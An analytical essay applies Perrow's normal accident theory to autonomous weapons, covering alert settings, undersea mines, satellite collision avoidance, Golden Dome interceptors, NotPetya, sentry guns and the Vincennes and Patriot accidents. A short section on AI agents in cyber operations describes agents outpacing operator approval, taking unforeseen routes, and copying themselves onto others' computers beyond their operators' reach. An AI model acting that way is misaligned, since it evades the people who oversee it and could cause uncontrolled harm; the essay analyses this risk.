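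Then the navy raises the alert. The software now classifies an unknown vessel near the patrol line as hostile and fires after 20 seconds. The replacement operator on duty needs 40 seconds to telephone the harbour and ask about the supply boat, so the slack is minus 20 seconds. The software has followed its instructions, and nobody has done anything that seemed careless at the time.

A person in the same position might hesitate because the vessel looks familiar, although the F-15 pilots' inspection shows how little a visual check can help. The software has one advantage over the units in Iraq because it can record every operator override. If the log shows 90 clicks on "ignore" for the same supply boat in three months, a supervisor can find the drift before the alert does any harm. Someone has to keep reading the log, though, and may gradually stop doing so.

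A navy could also practise going to alert with the guns disabled. The boats would mark the supply boat as a target, which would reveal the missing entry. The drill has to include the real lists and the replacement operators, since a drill with a freshly prepared list would test only the software.

### Firing authority, patrols and settings

Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces may give them advance permission to fire, called pre-delegated authority. In October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down. The American interceptors sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says any of their pilots could have fired at his own discretion. The alert had put those missiles on the interceptors for another purpose, and nobody in Washington had decided that a pilot should choose whether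 to fire them over the Bering Sea.

A line of code could give autonomous weapons authority in advance, such as permission to fire on any aircraft that crosses a boundary. That saves the time needed to request permission, but it also removes the moment when someone might refuse. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, a study of a secret American alert in October 1969, found that commanders ignored some presidential orders and carried out others more vigorously than required. Machines would carry out an alert as ordered, but a commander's reluctance can be a buffer against a bad order.

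Sending out extra patrols tightens coupling even if every boat keeps its peacetime settings. Six boats facing six rivals make 36 pairs that might react to each other. If both sides double their patrols, there are 144 pairs in the same strait, and the average distance between boats shrinks. In Bracken's account of interlocking alerts, each side might read the other's precaution as preparation for an attack.

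People also change settings under pressure, and several changes together can be worse than any one alone. The clearest case is the Patriot launchers that moved from standby to ready in 2003. In 1962, a crisis order required crews flying nuclear weapons between airfields to remove a cartridge that let the pilot drop the weapon in an emergency. Air Force safety rules required them to leave it in. One air division stopped the flights and objected, because a pilot who couldn't drop the weapon might have to abandon the whole aircraft over a minor fault. Its superiors replied that crisis orders took precedence, and the flights resumed.

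Governments publish little about how they change the settings of autonomous weapons in a crisis. Public accounts of the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, for example, don't include the firing orders in force at the time. The argument that crises will tighten coupling in these networks therefore rests mainly on older cases with people at the controls.

### Slower alerts and the fear of a first strike

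The simplest remedy is to keep weapons at lower readiness. Sagan argues that the United States and Russia should copy some of the newer nuclear states, which kept small arsenals, stored weapon parts away from the missiles and aircraft, and left civilians in control of the warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recommended removing rapid-launch options from American plans so that land-based missiles would not return to high alert in a crisis. Preventing that return matters a great deal, because a crisis is when people need the slack that low readiness provides. For armed drones, an equivalent would be to store the warheads separately or require a code from another unit before the drones can fire.

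A government that couldn't raise its alert level would have one less way to show that it is serious. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes how the United States put forces on alert almost routinely in Cold War crises, to deter opponents or support diplomacy.

A compulsory waiting period delays the switch between settings without ruling it out. Suppose the patrol boats can't switch to their under-attack setting until ten minutes after the order. Officers took about six minutes to dismiss the American false alarm of November 1979, so a ten-minute wait would have outlasted it. If a real attack gives 30 minutes' warning, the boats can still switch in time. With four minutes' warning, they would spend the first six minutes of the battle in the wrong setting.

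Separate approval means that the person who wants to change the mode needs a second person to agree. It works best if the second person understands the weapon and is free to refuse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, approved the order about the cartridge, but the people who saw the danger were in the division that had to obey it. A navy might therefore require agreement from both an admiral and an officer who knows the boats' software.

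One objection to all three remedies is that they invite a first strike. An enemy who knows about a ten-minute wait has a reason to attack during it, and fear of such an attack could make the slower side want to strike first. Sagan gives a good example, although he uses it to criticise rigid routines. In June 1967, Egypt lined up most of its aircraft wing-tip to wing-tip, and its dawn patrols always ended at 7.30. Israel attacked at 7.45, when the patrols had landed to refuel and the crews were at breakfast, and destroyed most of the force within hours.

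The objection is strongest for weapons that an enemy can destroy all at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that submarine missiles are hard to attack at sea, so leaders are under less pressure to launch them on warning. Leaders could likewise wait to use thousands of small drones in scattered stores, but they could not safely wait with a dozen armed boats at one pier. Spreading weapons out causes its own problems, as the bombers at Duluth showed, but planners can deal with many of them in advance by telling the host bases and rehearsing the move.

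A navy could also apply the waiting period only to attacks on other vessels and let the boats shoot down incoming missiles at once. This would protect the boats during the ten minutes without letting them start a battle. It would fail if the software mistook a rival's aircraft for a missile, so the boats would still need to stay far enough from the rival fleet to tell aircraft from missiles.

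## How do undersea, space, cyber and land systems differ?

Keeping rival fleets apart gives people more time, but they can use it only if they can see what is happening and send an order. On the surface of the sea, radar and radio usually allow both. Conditions differ in deep water, in orbit, on computer networks and on the ground, so weapons with the same degree of autonomy can fall in different places on Perrow's chart.

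Most of the differences between undersea, space, cyber and land systems come from how fast events happen, how well operators can observe and communicate, how crowded the surroundings are, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

| Domain | Speed | Observation and contact | Crowding | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea | Hours or days | Poor, with long silences | Few contacts | Rarely possible |
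| Space | Very fast, on predictable paths | Good tracking | Sparse, but orbits cross | Debris can stay for years |
| Cyber | Seconds or minutes | Fast links, many of them unknown | Very crowded | Sometimes, from backups |
| Land | Walking or driving pace | Hills, buildings and jamming interfere | Many civilians and obstacles | A robot can stop, but a shot can't |

It is tempting to assume that slow systems are loosely coupled and fast ones tightly coupled. Submarines and satellites are both counterexamples.

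### A torpedo that waits

The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, now retired, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor. According to the VP-4 Association, a naval veterans' group, the mine lay dormant and listened, ignoring surface ships and the sound signatures of friendly submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released the torpedo, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the definition used here.

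CAPTOR resembles the imaginary minefield, since each mine worked alone and had one shot. Recognising submarines by sound is less linear than reacting to the weight of a lorry, but submarines are rare, so a mine has few chances to make a mistake. If a mine hears two submarines a month, all of them friendly, and wrongly attacks one in 1,000, it would take about 40 years on average to make a mistake. A drone with the same error rate over a road with 500 vehicles an hour would make one about every two hours.

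That comparison assumes the mine's errors are random. If a shipyard fits a friendly submarine with a new propeller, the stored signature may no longer match, and every mine on its route could mistake it for an enemy. Like other mines, CAPTOR had an arming delay, which can give the vessel that lays the mine time to leave but doesn't protect a friendly submarine that arrives three months later.

The planned successor, Hammerhead, also holds a torpedo. Scott reports in *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* that it should detect targets at longer range, and that an uncrewed underwater vehicle will lay several at a time, secretly if necessary. With longer range, each mine will detect more vessels. The delivery vehicle also adds a common-mode connection. If its navigation has drifted by 5 km, the navy's chart will show every mine from that trip in the wrong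 place, and a captain who avoids the marked area may still sail into the mines.

### Plenty of time and nobody to use it

Navies are also acquiring large uncrewed submarines that can travel for long periods, such as the American Orca and the Australian Ghost Shark. Horowitz and colleagues explain that underwater communication works only over fairly short distances and carries little data. Longer links need a relay on the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam.

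Suppose an armed uncrewed submarine raises an antenna every 12 hours. Ten minutes after it dives, headquarters learns that a friendly submarine will enter its patrol area in five hours. The next chance to send a warning is 11 hours and 50 minutes away, so the slack is minus 6 hours and 50 minutes. Although events move slowly, headquarters can't intervene in time, just as a sailor can't approve each shot of a ship's last-defence gun. If the submarine raised its antenna every four hours, the warning would arrive with 70 minutes to spare, but an enemy would have more chances to find it.

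The Russian Poseidon torpedo is a more extreme case. It could travel for 57 hours from the Arctic to New York, according to Horowitz and colleagues' figures, and it might be impossible to recall on the way.

A slow undersea vehicle can do some of its own checking, which is a good argument for placing undersea weapons lower on the coupling axis than automatic air defences. It could follow an unfamiliar sound for an hour and compare it from several angles, which an air defence battery can't do with a missile. But this works only if the software flags the sound as uncertain, and more listening won't correct an outdated signature.

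Slow vehicles can also tighten the coupling of nuclear forces. Some analysts fear that networks of underwater drones will make missile submarines easy to find. Horowitz and colleagues think this fear is probably exaggerated, because a hunt can take hours or days and the drones would have to pass the target's position to one another over poor communication links. They add that a government might act on the fear even if it is wrong, by raising its alert level or giving field commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

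### A near miss with a week's notice

Satellites move thousands of times faster than submarines, but their operators can often see trouble coming days ahead. In late August 2019, American tracking data suggested that Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds, might hit Starlink 44, one of the first satellites in SpaceX's internet network. *ESA spacecraft dodges potential collision with Starlink satellite* gives their relative speed as 14.4 km per second. At that speed, nobody could react to the other satellite by watching it approach. But ESA (2019), the European Space Agency, had about a week's warning:

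- On Wednesday 28 August, ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it did not plan to move its satellite.
- On Thursday evening, the estimated chance of a collision passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for acting.
- On Sunday, with the chance at about 1 in 1,000, ESA decided to raise Aeolus's orbit by 350 metres.
- On Monday, Aeolus fired its thrusters three times, finishing 44 minutes before the predicted encounter.

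Aeolus made contact about half an hour after the encounter, and its operators knew that it was safe.

The coupling was loose because orbits are predictable, but the complexity was higher than the smooth outcome suggests. SpaceX missed a later warning that the risk had risen, and *European satellite in near collision with SpaceX Starlink craft* (2019) reports that the company blamed a bug in its on-call system. The risk calculated from public tracking data was below one in a million, about a thousandth of ESA's final estimate, so an observer using that data might have seen no reason for Aeolus to move. The manoeuvre could have looked hostile if the two satellites had belonged to rival militaries.

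SpaceX's early reply helped ESA, because ESA then knew that Starlink 44 would stay on its expected path. If both satellites had climbed 350 metres, the gap between them would have been the same as if neither had moved.

ESA called negotiation by email "archaic" and said operators would need automation as traffic grew. Starlink, which now has more than 10,000 satellites, uses automatic collision avoidance. Automation removes the wait for a reply, but two operators' programs can still steer their satellites in the same direction unless the operators share their plans or follow a common rule about which satellite moves.

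Each manoeuvre can also create new conflicts. If each one makes an average of 0.5 further manoeuvres necessary, an initial manoeuvre leads to two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If the average is 0.9, the total is ten. As orbits get more crowded, complexity could therefore increase gradually at first and then very quickly. A collision would make this worse because the fragments can't manoeuvre. ESA says that 90 per cent of its avoidance manoeuvres are already for dead satellites and debris.

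### Interceptors in orbit

A week's notice is possible for a satellite on a known orbit, but not for a missile that has just launched. Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, includes plans for orbiting interceptors that would hit a missile while its engines are still burning. A hit in this boost phase destroys the missile before it can release warheads and decoys. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, puts the boost phase at two to five minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for the warhead's coast through space.

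The boost phase leaves little time for a decision. Lamb's *The "Golden Dome"* says a typical solid-fuel missile burns for about 170 seconds. Even an automatic system probably couldn't fire until 45 seconds after ignition, and it would usually need at least 30 seconds more to confirm that the launch was an attack. That leaves the interceptor at most about 95 seconds to reach the missile.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, compare delays of 15, 30 and 45 seconds between a missile's launch and the interceptor's. They say that the shortest delay would leave "functionally no decision time" and that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. With a 15-second delay, an officer who needed 20 seconds to look up an announced launch would finish at least five seconds too late to stop the interceptor's launch. If the interceptor could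 still turn away in flight, the officer might have another minute or two.

Golden Dome's planners could give officers more time to decide, but they would have to buy more interceptors. An interceptor's range is its speed multiplied by the time it has left, so the area it protects grows with the square of that time. By Lair and colleagues' figures, the Russian Topol missile burns for 186 seconds, so a 45-second delay leaves an interceptor 141 seconds to reach it. An extra minute for a person to decide would cut this to 81 seconds and roughly triple the number of interceptors needed against a missile from a single site, since (141 ÷ 81)² is about three.

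Assumptions about decision time also help explain why published estimates differ. Lamb calculates that a defence against ten missiles, with 30 seconds to assess them, would need 40,000 interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office estimated 7,800 satellites for ten missiles, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Lair and colleagues infer from their own model that the budget office assumed a delay of roughly 15 seconds. The lower number may therefore depend partly on removing the human decision.

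A correct interception can also have unplanned effects. Lair and colleagues point out that it may destroy the rocket but leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could then fall on a country not involved in the conflict.

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow suggests missile defences in outer space as a possible addition to his list of risky systems. The interceptors described here would belong near the top of the coupling axis and well towards the complex side. However, no such system is in operation, and an analyst quoted in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) says there is no public design. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, argues that outside cost estimates misunderstand its design, and this placement may do so too.

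Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve contractors have passed ground tests and that flight tests will begin in 2027. According to Defense One, Guetlein has told lawmakers that the boost-phase interceptors won't go into production if they are unaffordable. The first stage of Golden Dome, due by 2028, mainly connects existing defences, which could increase complexity even if no interceptor reaches orbit.

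### NotPetya

Cyber weapons can spread faster than the people who release them can follow. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in updates to a Ukrainian tax program. The software combined two tools (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, *NotPetya*, 2021). One exploited a flaw in Windows to run code on other computers. The other collected passwords from a computer's memory, which let NotPetya enter machines where that flaw had already been fixed.

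The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed the tax program on a computer in Odessa. Within minutes, NotPetya was disabling Maersk's computers around the world, and 17 of the company's 76 ports stopped working. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network. If NotPetya took ten minutes to reach most offices, the slack was minus 110 minutes.

Maersk's backups failed together as well. About 150 servers held the records of who could use which system, and each could restore the others. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once, but they shared a network, so one attack could reach them all.

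A single Maersk server survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. Its connection was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to Britain by way of Nigeria. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. A cyber attack can be easier to undo than a torpedo strike, but this repair depended on an unrelated power cut.

NotPetya was a deliberate attack, so only the damage its makers did not intend counts as an accident. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate", while Steinberg and colleagues believe that Russia also meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. If so, Maersk was partly an intended victim. The clearest unintended victims are two Russian state companies, Rosneft and Gazprom. The attack was not completely out of control, since 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to a security firm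 cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). But Maersk, FedEx, Merck and Mondelez alone lost a total of about $1.7 billion.

Much of Maersk's loss was avoidable, as critics of normal accident theory could fairly point out. Its IT managers had warned about old software and a poorly divided network. The company had budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because the improvements didn't count towards IT executives' pay. Dividing the network better would have loosened the coupling, as Perrow recommends for industrial systems. The problem is harder to fix on the attackers' side, because no attacker can map every connection between a tax program in Odessa and the rest of the world.

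### Slower attacks and AI agents

Not every cyber operation spreads like NotPetya. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that attackers who gain speed, intensity of effects or control over them usually lose some of the other two. NotPetya's makers got speed and wide damage but less control. An operation against one computer that takes months to prepare would be much more loosely coupled, because its planners can stop at each stage. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations have limited strategic value, but Healey (2022) objects that this ignores several key factors.

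AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that can choose their own next steps, could change the trade-off. They can now carry out much of a cyber operation with little human direction. A worm such as NotPetya repeats the same instructions on every computer, whereas an agent could examine each one and leave hospitals alone. That would give attackers more control without making them wait. But the agent could also find a route its operators never considered, or misjudge what a computer is for, which makes its behaviour more complex than a worm's.

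Human operators find it hard to approve steps as fast as an agent proposes them. If an agent proposes a step every two seconds and an operator needs ten seconds to review each one, the agent must either slow down or take four out of five steps without approval. Operators could require approval only for steps that damage data or enter a new organisation's network, provided the agent can recognise those steps.

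How tightly coupled the system is also depends on where the agent runs. If the agent relies on a model in a data centre, the company that runs the model can cut it off within seconds of noticing a problem, so the system can be fairly loosely coupled. If the agent has copied itself and a model onto other people's computers, its operators may not know where all the copies are, and the system could be as tightly coupled as NotPetya.

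### Guns that stay put and robots that can stop

Land weapons usually move slowly and have a short range, but they work among people, animals, vehicles and buildings. A sentry gun sits on a fixed mount and has sensors that detect anyone approaching. South Korea and Israel have installed such guns along borders, and accounts differ on whether some models can fire without a person's approval.

The target's speed largely determines how much time an operator has. Suppose a gun covers a 300-metre strip in front of a fence and fires when someone reaches the fence, unless an operator cancels first. The operator needs 30 seconds to check the camera.

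| Target | Speed | Time to cross the strip | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.5 metres per second | 200 s | 170 s |
| Person running | 5 metres per second | 60 s | 30 s |
| Car | 20 metres per second | 15 s | −15 s |

A wider strip or a barrier that slows cars would give the operator more time. A fault in one gun is unlikely to spread to the others unless the guns share detections.

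Complexity depends on who can enter the strip. In a fenced zone where nobody lives, the gun has few kinds of object to tell apart. Even there, a patrol may return by another route, or a soldier may walk towards the gun to surrender. Near a village, the sensors also have to distinguish a farmer carrying a tool from a soldier carrying a rifle. The Red Cross, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, would probably say that no place is simple enough for such a gun. An army could answer that a closed border with clear warnings is almost simple enough.

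Ukraine uses ground robots mostly to carry supplies and evacuate wounded soldiers. Some lay mines or carry machine guns. Operators generally drive the robots and fire the guns by remote control, so the armed robots are semi-autonomous weapons at most, and an operator who is unsure can hold fire.

Ground robots have a physical advantage over the other systems because stopping is often a reasonable response to a fault or a lost link. An aeroplane that stops its engine comes down, and a satellite without power keeps moving along its orbit. A ground robot that halts in a field does little harm, and its operator can take time to work out what happened. But one that halts on the only road out can trap the vehicles behind it, and one carrying a wounded soldier may leave the soldier under fire. A robot designed to choose targets whenever its link drops would lose most of this advantage, because it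 could keep shooting after it stopped moving.

### Ranges on the chart

These placements assume that the weapons work as intended in ordinary conditions. Officers who use undersea weapons might place them lower on the coupling axis because contacts are rare, while critics would stress the long periods without communication. Satellite operators could argue that good traffic rules will keep collision avoidance loosely coupled even in crowded orbits.

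| System | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo mine | Linear side to the middle | Loose if friendly submarines stay away, near the top if they don't |
| Armed uncrewed submarine | Around the middle | Middle to near the top, depending on how often it makes contact |
| Satellite collision avoidance | Middle to complex as orbits fill up | Lower half with days of warning, upper half with minutes |
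| Space-based interceptors, as planned | Well inside the complex half | Near the top |
| Self-spreading cyber weapon | Far towards the complex side | Near the top |
| AI agent in a cyber operation | Well inside the complex half | Lower half if people can cut it off, near the top if it spreads by itself |
| Sentry gun | Linear side in a closed zone, complex near civilians | Lower half for people on foot, upper half for vehicles |
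| Remote-controlled ground robot | Around the middle | Lower half |

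## Do real military accidents bear the chart out?

All of these ranges come from reasoning about designs rather than counting accidents. If Perrow is right, accidents with complex, tightly coupled weapons should often be system accidents, in which several faults combine unexpectedly. The 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by an American cruiser's missiles seems to fit that description. It is a good test because investigators could check the crew's memories against the ship's recordings.

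### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. It was a regular flight but left 27 minutes late, and its route took it towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

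The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the system's recordings with what key members of the crew believed.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe reply | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
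| Height at launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | Inside an airway 20 nautical miles wide | Off the usual route and moving to attack |

The wrong identification probably began because the device that read friend-or-foe replies didn't follow the aircraft selected on the operator's screen. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and its symbol moved towards the ship, but the device stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, until he moved it by hand. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and the investigators think the device picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator then reported that the airliner was an F-14.

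The error about height is harder to explain. The cruiser's four large screens could not show height, so the crew had to read it from a smaller display and compare it with an earlier reading. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, one operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending. He may have mistaken its distance, which was falling, for its height. The investigators also suggest that stress made him see what he expected.

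The political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes another possibility in *Machine Failing*. *Vincennes* first listed the airliner as track 4474, and Aegis may then have automatically switched it to 4131, a number that came from the frigate USS *Sides*. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who asked for the height of 4474 would have got that aircraft's height instead of the airliner's.

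The official investigators ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding doesn't cover 4474. Their timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the crew's figure of 445 knots, which suggests a mix-up. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and the investigators trace the figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

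The captain learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he first heard that the aircraft was descending 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. The display in front of his air defence adviser showed it climbing. A 5-second glance would have left 15 to 25 seconds of slack, but the adviser trusted the operator and didn't look. Meanwhile a gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim the other one that books fell off desks. Another officer said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.

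Much of this supports Perrow. The crew could probably have coped with a misdirected device, a late airliner, a jammed gun or a wrong height on its own, but they met all four within minutes. However, the captain of *Sides*, which was only 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft, judged it harmless. Nobody was shooting at *Sides*, and the airliner wasn't flying towards it. The gun battle may therefore have tightened the coupling as much as the technology did.

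The investigators concluded that the captain of *Vincennes* might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. This finding supports automation less than it seems to, because Aegis couldn't tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. An automatic mode would have needed a rule for an unknown aircraft that kept approaching and didn't answer warnings. The airliner didn't answer, probably because its pilot was too busy to listen to the distress frequency the ship was using to call him.

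### What Ding looked for

Ding looks for the causes of such accidents years before they happen, when officials and contractors decide what the software will do. He thinks most explanations start too late, with the crew on watch. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will operate it try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects this process to produce confusing displays, hazards that designers miss because they don't know how crews will use the system, and known hazards that cost too much to fix.

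He studied three accidents and one success, all American. Other writers had already blamed the accidents on complexity or poor training, so his theory faced a fairly hard test. In each case, he looked for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that added no complexity and that better training could not have fixed. He also asked whether the way a contractor developed the software had made it complex or left its operators unprepared.

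Ding interviewed engineers and officials because military inquiries tend to avoid procurement. He counts more than 70 references to the captain in the *Vincennes* report and none to RCA, which built Aegis.

### His four cases

Ding's best evidence on *Vincennes* is that the ship's display had no indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, wanted one in the mid-1970s and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. Managers had some good reasons to resist, including limited screen space and the risk of overloading the crew, and they said the Navy had never asked for it. Jaffe says the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also found that Aegis crews in trials could work out roughly when a test threat would come and from which direction.

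He thinks the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 only partly fit normal accident theory. He accepts that the loss of the F/A-18 fits it fairly well. But testers already knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. Its captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode that let several stations take control, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. He was used to this mode partly because he couldn't understand some of the automatic functions. Operators told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists when it modernised the system.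 Ding acknowledges that the crew was also tired and poorly trained, and that the transferable controls added needless complexity.

The success was the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US military flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. An Air Force software unit called Kessel Run had developed the planning tool in short cycles, with users trying each version. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours, using reports from the people scheduling the aircraft.

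### A clock error with a known fix

Ding's clearest example is outside his four cases. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped the missile did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the battery's clock, which counted tenths of a second. The computer converted this count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next, but it could store only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, which shifted the area where the computer looked for the Scud by 687 metres.

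The Army knew about the drift two weeks before the attack:

- On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At 50 per cent, which a battery would reach after about 20 hours, Patriot would lose a Scud.
- On 16 February it released corrected software.
- On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that meant.
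- On 26 February, a day too late, the software reached Dhahran.

According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the new software had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Even without it, the crew could have reset the clock to zero by switching the computer off and on, which took at most 90 seconds. They had 20 hours to do this after each restart, so nearly all of that time was slack, but the warning did not include a time limit.

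In Perrow's terms this was therefore a component failure, not an accident that complexity and tight coupling made inevitable. His supporters could still point out that the crew had no way to see the drift. GAO reports that American commanders decided against data recorders because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown. This suggests they didn't fully understand how the parts of their system interacted.

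### What four cases can show

Ding makes a strong case that early design decisions contributed to these accidents, but he can't show how much the waterfall model raises the risk, because he has no sample of waterfall projects that went well. If 95 per cent of American military software came from waterfall projects, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall software 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), even if the method made no difference. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow similarly complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without examining plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

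The Kabul case is only weak evidence. A scheduling tool differs from a missile system in many ways besides how its makers developed it, and nobody was trying to deceive it. Ding himself warns that one mission doesn't prove a system safe over years of use, and that frequent software releases may be a poor choice for nuclear command.

Ding's theory is also partly compatible with Perrow's. A contractor who never talks to operators may build the hidden connections and misleading displays that Perrow describes. Ding acknowledges this, and his main objection to normal accident theory is that it leaves out how the system came to have these features.

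### Organisations with good safety records

High reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, also challenge Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, and found organisations that did hazardous work with very few accidents. They credited training, learning from experience, backup staff and junior people's freedom to act. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

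The best reply comes from Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, who argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that most of these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled, and so were never in Perrow's dangerous corner. The high reliability researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when officers could delay or divert flights. They also wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. A high reliability theorist could answer that good organisations create this slack and knowledge themselves, but those organisations would still be moving out of the dangerous corner rather than working safely in it.

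The freedom to abort is also harder to copy in air defence, because a crew that holds fire may let a missile through, whereas a sailor who stops a landing almost always makes everyone safer.

Reliability does not guarantee safety either. Leveson and colleagues describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a normal burst of signals as they unfolded. As specified, the software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early, so the craft crashed even though every part had worked.

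Dulac and colleagues add that researchers should compare accident rates for a particular activity over equal operating time. By that measure, carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. Dulac and colleagues also cite *Vincennes* as evidence that combat strongly affects even organisations of this kind.

### Leveson's case against the chart

Leveson and her co-authors also criticize Perrow. They argue that he thought accidents were inevitable because safety measures add complexity, but that he considered only one engineering measure, redundancy. Other measures can make a system simpler. A factory can replace a toxic material with a harmless one, and a designer can shape plugs so that each fits only the right socket.

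This is a good argument against fatalism but a little unfair to Perrow, who recommended redesigning some dangerous systems to be more linear and loosely coupled. Both sides agree that simpler designs often do less or cost more. They disagree mainly about how often people will accept those drawbacks, and a military that expects to fight a faster enemy may accept them less often than a chemical company would.

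Dulac and colleagues also say that tight coupling itself leads to complexity, because a part with close ties to many others can affect them in more ways. If so, a weapon that moves up the chart will tend to move right as well. Perrow's two lists of traits already overlap, so the axes are not independent. They are still worth measuring separately, because dams are tightly coupled without being very complex, and universities are the reverse. But an analyst shouldn't treat a high score on both axes as two separate warnings.

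Leveson and colleagues' most damaging objection is that the chart doesn't match accident rates. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners crash very rarely, yet both are in the dangerous quadrant. Mining is lower on the chart and has a terrible safety record. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred some placements from a rough idea of how often each system had system accidents. If he did, those accidents can't serve as evidence for the chart.

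Perrow's defenders can reply that the chart concerns only system accidents, and that most mining accidents are component failures. This fits his definitions, but it depends on how each accident is classified, and people disagree about that. *Technology Review* wrote in 2000 that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* had borne out his warnings "perfectly", although Perrow did not count them as system accidents.

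### A thin record

Military accidents are too few, and too poorly documented, to show whether the chart is right. The public version of the *Vincennes* report leaves out most of the rules of engagement. Early accounts can also be wrong. The Pentagon first said that the airliner had been descending. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* then reported that officials, citing radar on two nearby frigates, contradicted this. The investigation later found that one of the frigates had never had the airliner on its radar.

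A bigger gap is the lack of published operating hours, which also made the air defence losses hard to compare. If one automatic gun has made three mistaken attacks in 30,000 hours and another has made one in 2,000, the second makes mistakes five times as often, even though it has made fewer in total.

Without such figures, nobody can use the chart to predict how many accidents a weapon will have, but it can still help engineers compare two versions of the same weapon and decide what to change. After the 1988 shootdown, the investigators suggested making the friend-or-foe device automatically follow the selected aircraft, which would remove a hidden interaction. They wanted height shown on the large screens, which would make information more direct. They also wanted airliners to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, well away from anything that looked like an attack. Each change moves the system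 in a direction Perrow would recommend.

The chart would have been less help at Dhahran. An engineer could have scored the Patriot system on all fourteen of Perrow's criteria and still missed the clock error. Asking the crews how long they left the computer running might have exposed it.
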